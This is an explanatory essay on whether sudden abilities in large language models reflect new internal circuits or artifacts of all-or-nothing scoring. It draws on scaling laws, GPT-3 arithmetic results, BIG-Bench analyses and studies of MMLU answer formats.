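# Sudden abilities in language models: new internal circuits or artifacts of measurement

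## The claim that abilities appear suddenly, and the two explanations

An emergent ability in large language models is one that small models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. By 2022, researchers had reported dozens of these abilities in arithmetic, exam questions, word puzzles and other tasks. They have since disagreed about what the reports mean. Some think a new internal circuit forms at a certain point. Others think the network improves steadily, but strict scoring hides the improvement until late.

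A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The error on a single token is the per-token loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The standard measure of how well a model predicts language is its average loss on text it wasn't trained on.

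That average behaves very regularly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with enough data and training, the loss follows

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16 percent. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and of computing power, and researchers call all of them scaling laws. Later versions add a floor, $L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, with $C$ standing for size, data or compute, since loss on real text cannot fall to zero. These are curve fits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models whose slopes differ from one regime to another, and according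 to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) the reason for the power law remains unclear. Still, the fits are good enough that a lab can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a big one.

The forecast doesn't cover what the big model will be able to do. The classic example comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI gave eight models of increasing size 2,000 two-digit additions, with zero, one or 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted an answer only if it was exactly right.

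| Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 0.7% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 0.7% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% | 19.6% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |

Always answering 99 would score about 1 percent, so the smallest models are close to guessing. Three-digit addition looks even more abrupt. With 50 examples, the 13-billion-parameter model scores under 10 percent and the 175-billion-parameter model scores 80.2. But the family has no model between those two sizes, a gap of more than thirteenfold, so some of the steepness comes from OpenAI's choice of sizes. The shape of the curve also depends on how many examples the prompt contains. As that number changes, the 13-billion-parameter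 model scores 15, 73 or 55 percent on the same kind of sum.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected such cases and gave the usual definition of emergent abilities as those "not present in smaller models" but present in larger ones. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it. One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score near zero until about $2 \cdot 10^{22}$ training operations (13 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA models do so until about $10^{23}$ (68 billion).

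Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, split the idea into two parts. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability means that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw. The Georgetown research center CSET points out, in CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that the one-sentence definition mentions neither. Read literally, it would cover the basketball skills that NBA players have and their five-year-old selves lacked. Wei and colleagues clearly meant both parts, but the parts can come apart: a sharp rise may be easy to forecast once somebody finds the right quantity to track, and a gentle one may surprise everybody. (The word has looser uses too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several, including any property that a model shows without explicit training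 for it. Those have no direct bearing on jumps.)

The best evidence that abilities appear unpredictably is probably Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. That suspicion proved wrong when Google scaled PaLM, a model of the same general design, to 540 billion parameters and it scored above chance.

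All of these thresholds are now out of date, and they were never fixed properties of the tasks. Wei and colleagues themselves list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggest better data and design as likely reasons. By the time of *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 100 percent on a set of simple additions without special training in arithmetic.

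### Three axes

A jump is always a jump along some axis, and people often confuse three of them.

The GPT-3 table compares models by size. Each row is a separate network measured after its training ended, and no single network jumped from 55 to 100 percent. Plots against training compute look much the same because developers have mostly increased size and compute together.

The second axis is the training step. Researchers save copies of one network as it trains and test each copy to see whether a score, or a structure inside the network, changes within a short stretch. A jump during training need not produce a jump across model sizes. If a structure forms within a few hundred steps in every run, whatever the model's size, the finished models may all have the ability. Conversely, there can be a gap between two finished models even though the larger one improved gradually throughout its training.

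The third way to order models is by pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text. Wei and colleagues did a version of this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with two model families from DeepMind. Both families score around the 25 percent chance level at 7 billion parameters, but their largest models, Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Chinchilla (70 billion), score far above it. Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same training compute, so their high scores nearly line up when plotted against compute, even though Gopher is four times larger. The plot against loss looked similar to the one against compute, though Wei and colleagues warn that the match may not last as training methods change.

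### Partial rules and general algorithms

The dispute matters for more than forecasting, because a jump might reflect a change in how a network works. A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. It can implement a heuristic, which is a narrow rule that helps only on some inputs, or a general algorithm, which is one procedure that gives correct answers across a whole class of inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

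Take 47 + 38. The general algorithm is the one from school: add 7 and 8, write 5, carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The same steps work for numbers of any length. Now imagine a network with three heuristics instead:

- if one number ends in 7 and the other in 8, favor answers that end in 5;
- if one number is in the forties and the other in the thirties, favor answers from 70 to 88;
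- if both of those numbers are in the upper half of their ten, favor answers from 80 to 88.

Only 85 satisfies all three, so the network gets the sum right without carrying. For 47 + 31 the third rule doesn't apply, and even with a rule for sums ending in 8, the network would need another rule to rule out 88 and leave 78. With enough such rules it could pass any test of two-digit addition and still fail at six-digit addition.

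Consolidation is the replacement of many heuristics by fewer, more general algorithms as scale or training increases. Test scores are a poor guide to whether consolidation has happened. The GPT-3 team searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, found only 17, and noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that the model was computing the answers. This is decent evidence that it had not memorized a table of sums, but a bundle of heuristics could produce the same pattern. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, does addition without the general rules one would expect of a model that adds well.

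The same ambiguity remains in much more capable models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except when Gemini could run code. In most of their errors, those three models either shifted one number out of line with the other or got the carry wrong where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. A person doing column addition carelessly makes the same mistakes, but a rough estimate of size, without carrying, would plausibly fail at the same borderline sums. GPT-5 also did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its input arrives in three-digit chunks, and column addition gives no reason to expect that pattern.

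Whether a network learns general algorithms or a bundle of narrow rules matters for theories about advanced AI. Much of that theory treats the system as one coherent reasoner, with beliefs that are consistent across topics and aims that carry over to new situations. That picture fits a network of general algorithms fairly well, but it fits a bundle of narrow rules badly, because the bundle's behavior in an unfamiliar situation would depend on which rules happened to apply. A general method for addition is a long way from a general reasoner. But if networks do not replace narrow rules with a general method even in arithmetic, where that method is short and the training data probably contain countless examples, that is some reason to doubt that they do so elsewhere.

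### The two explanations

On the circuit explanation, scores jump because something new has formed in the network. Many computations help only when all their parts are present. When a model adds two numbers, for example, detecting a carry doesn't improve the answer until another part of the network adds the carry to the next column. The parts can therefore accumulate with little effect on the score, which rises when the last one forms. Size can matter because it limits which computations fit in the network. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task requiring $l$ steps in sequence may need a network with on the order of $l$ layers. There is direct evidence that some circuits form quickly. The best known are induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. Wei and colleagues also found three BIG-Bench tasks where scores still jumped under metrics that give partial credit.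 When they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers, it fell even at sizes where the scores were flat, but on the tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve bent at about the scale where the scores began to rise sharply. The bend fits a change inside the network, but it is weak evidence because the curve is based on so few models.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the jumps without new internal machinery. They assume that the probability of each correct token rises smoothly with scale, as the scaling laws suggest. An exact-match score for a five-digit answer requires all five digits to be right, so it stays near zero while the model often gets individual digits wrong, then climbs fast. Multiple-choice accuracy gives no credit until the right option becomes more probable than the others, and then it gives full credit. A short test adds to the effect because a success rate of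 one in ten thousand looks the same as zero. If new machinery were responsible, they argue, the jump should appear under any reasonable metric. Instead, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labeled by hand on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

The second paper was so influential that the US House Science Committee wrote that it had debunked the first, according to CSET. That overstates the disagreement, because Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth metrics only after others had seen the jumps. CSET adds that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

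The two papers can both be right about the same ability, because one is about what happens in the network and the other is about the shape of a graph. Surveys still tend to set them against each other, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) contains an early hint that the two are compatible. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest GPT-3 models gave no significant probability to the right names, larger ones favored George Washington for both, and only still larger models got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout, even as the models passed through what look like distinct stages of understanding.

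A circuit for carrying in addition might grow stronger gradually between 1 and 10 billion parameters. Each digit of the answer would become steadily more likely to be correct, but the exact-match score would leap near the end of that range. The circuit would be real and new, but the suddenness would come from the scoring, which gives no credit unless every digit is right. A circuit could also form abruptly but help on so few problems that the overall score hardly moves.

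## How all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look sudden

The scoring explanation is based on a short calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues. They assume that loss falls smoothly with model size, calculate the resulting exact-match score, and get a curve that looks much like the published jumps.

### From loss to accuracy

Suppose a family of models answers questions whose correct answer is $L$ tokens long, and the loss on each of those tokens falls as a power of the model's size $N$:

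$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Here $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. (The loss is now $\ell$, because $L$ stands for the length of the answer.) The power law is only for illustration, and another smooth decline would do. Since the loss is $-\ln p$, the probability of a correct token is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

Exact match gives credit only if all $L$ tokens are right. If every token has the same probability $p$ of being right, whatever happens to the others, then

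$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

The smoother alternative is token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, and its expected value is $L(1-p)$. For a five-token answer the two scores compare like this:

| $p$ | Loss per token | Accuracy, $p^5$ | Expected wrong tokens, $5(1-p)$ |
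|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each rise of 0.1 in $p$ reduces the average number of wrong tokens by 0.5, but it raises accuracy much more when $p$ is already high. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5 percentage points, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26.

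To see the effect of model size, suppose $p$ is 0.5 for a model with 350 million parameters and 0.95 for one with 175 billion. That requires $a \approx 0.42$, and the formula then gives these accuracies:

| Parameters | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 1.3 billion | 67% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 6.7 billion | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 175 billion | 95% | 77% | 36% |

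A researcher who tested these models on one-token answers would report steady progress, but might well report an emergent ability if the answers were 20 tokens long.

On a logarithmic size axis, longer answers shift the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, so it gets no steeper. Since $L\,(c/N)^a = (L^{1/a}c/N)^a$, making the answer five times longer has the same effect as dividing every model's size by $5^{1/a}$, which is about 46 here. The shift brings the long flat stretch near zero into the range of sizes that people test.

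### Thresholds and short tests

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even without long answers. On a question with two options, the probability a model gives the correct one might rise from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60 as models grow. Only the most probable option counts as the model's answer, so the grades are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. A continuous alternative is the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option. It falls from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16 (lower is better), with no jump as the probability passes 0.5.

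A whole test's score jumps only when many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the test score as $P(Z_s > \tau)$, the chance that a continuous score $Z_s$ at scale $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The steepness then depends on how much $Z_s$ varies. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the analogy of an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows steadily, but the share of successful jumps rises sharply as the height nears one meter.

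The less the athlete's jumps vary, the more sharply the success rate rises as the average jump improves. In a hypothetical case with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters, the athlete clears the hurdle about 2 percent of the time when the average jump is 90 centimeters and 98 percent of the time when it is 110. With a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, the same rise in success rate would take only 8 centimeters of progress. By the same logic, scores should rise more sharply on a test of equally hard questions than on one that mixes easy and hard questions.

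Short tests also hide progress, because the smallest possible score above zero on $n$ questions is $1/n$. OpenAI used 2,000 problems per arithmetic task in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, so the smallest nonzero score was 0.05 percent. On five-token answers, a model with $p = 0.2$ is right 32 times as often as a smaller model with $p = 0.1$. But on 2,000 problems, the smaller model has a 98 percent chance of scoring exactly zero, and the larger one still has a 53 percent chance. On 100 problems, even a model with $p = 0.3$ would score zero more than three-quarters of the time.

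Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, avoided this problem without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are right or it reaches a cap of around 100,000 attempts, then divides successes by attempts to estimate the success rate. They trained models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates on the order of one in 100,000 that rose steadily with size. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task often cited as an emergent ability, the largest of these models succeeded on about 0.26 percent of attempts. An ordinary test would probably have missed most of this progress.

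When success rates are this low, some of the successes may be luck. Hu and colleagues dropped films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model could produce those by accident. Their method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because guessing already scores 25 percent on four-option questions and the noise from guessing can hide a small real gain.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

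Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on arithmetic. They used the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 family that they could query in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved gradually. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

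The rescoring is the cleanest part of the paper because it scores the same outputs in a different way. It is good evidence that exact match produced much of the apparent suddenness in these data. But four models can't show much about whether the improvement was smooth. The largest model has 175 billion parameters, 26 times as many as the next largest, which has 6.7 billion. The graph would look the same whether the error rate fell evenly across that gap or dropped all at once at 20 billion.

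Several other models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were closed to outside researchers, so the next test used published BIG-Bench results. To find candidate jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues took a formula from the BIG-Bench project. For scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in order of model size, it is

$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

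with a plus sign if the best result comes at a larger size than the worst. The formula compares the total change with a typical step. Scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent give 4, while 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 percent give 60. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks prefer, at most 5 showed possible emergence for any combination of task and model family.

Because the formula only flags candidates, they also used hand-made labels from Jason Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list with 67 BIG-Bench tasks. The labeled cases fell under 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade made up the 92 percent mentioned earlier. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If most of its tasks rely on them, most jumps would turn up there whatever the cause. (Chance could also produce some of the jumps, as Schaeffer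 and colleagues point out. With more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there are a great many curves to look through.)

The LaMDA results avoid this problem because BIG-Bench had published the models' outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the count of metrics because it compares two scores on the same tasks and models, but it covers only one model family and only multiple-choice tasks.

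Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities:

- They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but it jumped when the network had to classify several characters correctly to get any credit.
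- They did the same with convolutional networks, an older design for images, and handwritten digits.

These experiments prove that a metric can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Because the researchers chose the metric to produce a jump, the experiments can't show that the earlier jumps in language models arose the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. In their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some". In both versions they say the paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models, and in the published one they add that some may be genuinely abrupt while others come from the metric.

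### What the formula assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not independent and that $p$ is not constant. For exact match, this matters less than one might think. A language model writes one token at a time, so its chance of producing the correct answer is exactly the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token after the correct tokens before it. Those are the probabilities behind the per-token loss. For a single question, then, $e^{-\text{total loss}}$ is the chance of full marks, and no independence is necessary. (This holds if the model samples its tokens at random. If it always writes its most probable token, each token behaves more like a multiple-choice question.)

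Averaging token accuracy over questions can also make $p^L$ a poor estimate of whole-answer accuracy. Two networks could both get 80 percent of tokens right on five-token answers. If one has an 80 percent chance of getting each token right on every question, its accuracy is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. If the other answers 60 percent of the questions perfectly and gets tokens right half the time on the rest, its accuracy is 61 percent. Both average one wrong token per answer, so their average edit distance is the same. A model with narrow rules that fully solve some kinds of problem would look more like the second network, and its accuracy could rise much more gradually than $p^L$ suggests.

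$L$ is also easy to miscount, because one token can contain several digits. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4's vocabulary can represent the string 123 as one, two or three tokens. A five-digit sum may therefore involve only two or three predictions.

The most important assumption is that $p$ rises smoothly. The scaling law for ordinary text isn't enough to establish this. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a model would have to be about $10^{15}$ times larger to raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95. The loss on the digits of a sum must therefore fall far faster than the average loss, and it may not fall smoothly even if the average does.

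Converting accuracy back into loss is one way to test whether the underlying improvement is smooth. Accuracy is $e^{-L\ell}$, so $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ gives the total loss on the answer, without the distortion from exact match. If that loss follows a power law, plotting $\ln(-\ln(\text{accuracy}))$ against $\ln N$ gives a straight line. Hu and colleagues got nearly straight lines on Emoji Movie, on a BIG-Bench test about dates and on HumanEval, a programming test. These results support smooth improvement, although their results on some other tasks curved away from the line.

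The two-digit additions from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* don't fit a straight line. With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy was 12.1 percent at 2.7 billion parameters, 19.6 percent at 6.7 billion and 73.0 percent at 13 billion, which implies losses of 2.11, 1.63 and 0.31. The loss fell by 23 percent when the model grew 2.5-fold, then by 81 percent when it doubled. With 50 examples, the two drops are 12 and 72 percent. Answer length can't explain why the second drop is larger, because the answers are the same length at every model size.

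This check is rough because it treats all the sums as equally hard. Part of the bend may also come from digits flipping from wrong to right, if the models always wrote their most probable digit. Still, the formula with a steady power law does not reproduce these scores. Schaeffer and colleagues tested harder arithmetic on a later version of the family and had no model with 13 billion parameters, the size where the bend appears.

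Even where $p$ rises smoothly, the rise doesn't show how the model computes the answer. In four-digit addition, a model can often get the first digit from a rough estimate of size and the last digit from a table of the 100 sums of two single digits. The middle digits are harder because they depend on carries. Edit distance would improve gradually whether the model picked up such tricks one after another or slowly strengthened a single carrying circuit. Telling these two cases apart requires looking inside the network.

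### Exact answers and tasks with many steps

Some replies accept the arithmetic but question its importance. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help measure whether the model can add, and any rule for assigning that credit would be arbitrary.

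Edit distance is a good example of that arbitrariness. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* defends partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, where 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. The correct answer is 378, so counting wrong digits favors 376, but it gives the same credit to 978, which is off by 600. If the vocabulary holds 378 as a single token, counting wrong tokens gives 376 no more credit than 999.

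I think Wei is right about what users want, but this doesn't answer the point about causes.

All-or-nothing scoring can be right for users and still make the curve look sudden. Wei granted that smooth scores would be very valuable if they let researchers forecast the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. The formula partly answers this, since scores for long exact answers should stay near zero the longest, but it gives no date or size without a forecast of $p$.

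Wei also rejects the idea that the jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. When Wei redrew one of the 2022 graphs on a linear axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. Developers also tend to increase size by multiples (PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so a logarithmic axis suits the sizes they choose between.

Barak goes further in Windows on Theory, arguing that the sharpness comes partly from the task. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the result. A program with one serious bug may not run at all. The chance of success is then a product of many probabilities, much like $p^L$, and changing the metric doesn't make a broken program work. Researchers could in principle track each step separately, but Barak notes that they may not know what the steps are until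 somebody has solved the task. This argument can't explain every case, since multiple-choice questions that need only one step also produce jumps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the product around and ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the model never corrects a mistake, the length it can complete with success rate $s$ is

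$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with $p = 0.99$ would complete a task of 69 steps about half the time, while a model with $p = 0.999$ would do the same on a task of 693 steps. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point. On a task of 300 steps, the first would succeed about 5 percent of the time and the second about 74 percent.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came in, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant $p$ close to 1 can't produce that, so accuracy per step must have fallen during the runs. The models' own errors were part of the reason. When the researchers planted wrong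 totals in the earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

A long chain of steps makes success rare at first, but it doesn't make progress speed up. Hu and colleagues prove this for steps whose losses each follow a power law with its own exponent. The total loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because the slowest-improving steps come to make up most of it. On their plot of $\ln(-\ln(\text{accuracy}))$ against $\ln N$, the curve for such a task flattens as models grow. The curve for GPT-3's addition results instead gets steeper between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, so a chain of smoothly improving steps cannot explain the steepening.

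## Whether jumps survive continuous measures and can be forecast

If scoring alone produced the reported jumps, they should vanish under a continuous metric, which changes gradually when the model's probabilities change gradually. Continuous measurements on small models should also be enough to forecast when a larger model will start to succeed. Each prediction has held for some tasks and failed for others.

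### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran the most systematic test of the first prediction. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and kept the architecture, the mix of English and Chinese text and the tokenization the same. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

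Three of the models have 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested saved copies about every 43 billion tokens and found that the three models scored about the same at the same loss. Another 28 models, which had at most 6 billion parameters and were trained on far less text, fell on the same curves of score against loss. The three main models have 24, 28 and 58 layers, so their similar scores are some evidence against the idea that these abilities need a minimum number of layers.

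On eight of the datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11 percent for the correct next token. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on them. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually as the loss fell further, without a sudden jump.

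To rule out an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct answer, and the bend stayed in the same place. If the models had been getting steadily better at telling right options from wrong ones, this probability should have risen earlier. Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, which requires several steps of working and an exact final number, so its flat stretch could still come from multiplying many probabilities together, as in the $p^L$ calculation.

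The Brier score was less clear-cut, because it was already improving at losses above 2.2. That looks like the gradual progress that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found when they rescored LaMDA. Du and colleagues answer that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Their version adds up the squared errors on all four options, where the right value is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose a model is certain of A on every question. A quarter of the time A is correct and the score is 0. Otherwise the score is $1 + 1 = 2$, so the average is 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 percent always scores

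$$0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

On four-choice questions, a model that picks answers at random with full confidence has an expected Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option equal probability scores 0.75. The second has half the error of the first, though neither uses the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of more than guessing, and Du and colleagues' models didn't score below it until their loss reached the same threshold at which their accuracy began to rise.

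They apply this check to the LaMDA results too. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided each Brier score by the number of options, guessing would score 0.25 on a task with two options and 0.16 on a task with five. By that standard, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks in their graph. The smooth curves would then show that smaller models became less confident in wrong answers as they grew, but that only the largest had the ability. This weakens what looked like the best evidence for the scoring explanation on BIG-Bench, although the division by the number of options is an assumption.

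The loss on the correct option has a similar flaw, since it can fall just because the model learns what answers look like in general. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong options became more probable along with right ones, and their probabilities diverged only at the end of training.

Other groups have also seen MMLU take off under continuous scores. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found it there and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion training tokens, both in accuracy and in the probability of the correct answer. (Seeds matter as well: in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), MMLU results form two clusters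 even when scored by loss.)

A sharp bend can appear in the loss itself, before any scoring rule is applied. Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task on transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), the symbols that dictionaries use for pronunciation. As the models grow, the loss on the correct answer has a large kink that could not be predicted from the earlier trend. On a task with modified arithmetic, the loss is slightly smoother. These curves include too few model sizes to show how abrupt the change was. But the scoring explanation requires the loss on the task to fall smoothly, and on the IPA task it apparently didn't.

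### Learning to answer with a letter

A bend that survives a continuous metric need not involve any new ability to reason. The usual MMLU prompt lists four options and asks for a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of a question about the color of corn. The model has to work out that the answer is yellow and then find that yellow is option A. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. A model that knows the answer but can't bind it to a letter will have chance accuracy, and it will also assign the correct letter a probability of about 25 percent.

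Madaan and colleagues measured how much the format matters. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds, each on 210 billion tokens. When the models had to answer with a letter, they averaged 25.9 percent on MMLU, which is about chance. When the team removed the list of options from the prompt and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the same models averaged 37.5 percent on the same questions. That score rose steadily during training, while the letter score fluctuated.

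After the letter score jumped in the 13-billion-parameter run, it overtook the answer-text score. Strong models generally do better with letters. Llama 3, a later Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 78.7 percent by letter and 60.6 percent by text. Seeing the options side by side presumably helps a model that can use the list.

So part of what MMLU is meant to test was already in the network while the score for choosing the right letter was flat. The jump may still come from a new circuit, but a circuit that connects answers to letters is much narrower than the knowledge of law or physics that the exam covers.

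Other studies have also found that abilities appear later in some question formats than in others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model on a set of facts in several formats during training. The model could first complete sentences with the facts at 70,000 training steps, answer open questions about them at 85,000, answer multiple-choice questions at 99,000 and answer negated multiple-choice questions at 868,000. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) likewise found that less demanding formats revealed abilities earlier in the training of OLMo 7B, an open model. In that study, however, choosing between given answers to an analogy was easier than producing the answer, so multiple choice does not always come late.

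One result in Du and colleagues' data fits the format explanation poorly. RACE, a reading test, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but scores on it rose from the start. If using the format were the only obstacle, scores on RACE and MMLU should have risen above chance at the same point. Du and colleagues suspect the difference is difficulty, since a RACE question comes with the article it asks about and an MMLU question may need professional knowledge. But difficulty can't explain why Madaan and colleagues' models were at chance when scored by letter and well above it when scored by text on the same questions. Difficulty and format probably both matter. The format explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the model writes out its answer.

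If a missing format skill kept MMLU scores low, scores in unrelated subjects should start to improve sharply at about the same scale. Wei and colleagues split the results of Gopher and Chinchilla into humanities, social science, STEM and other subjects. The four curves had similar shapes, although the largest models gained most in social science and least in STEM. This is consistent with a shared obstacle, but there are no results between 7 billion parameters and the largest models, so nobody can tell whether the subjects improved at the same point.

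### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

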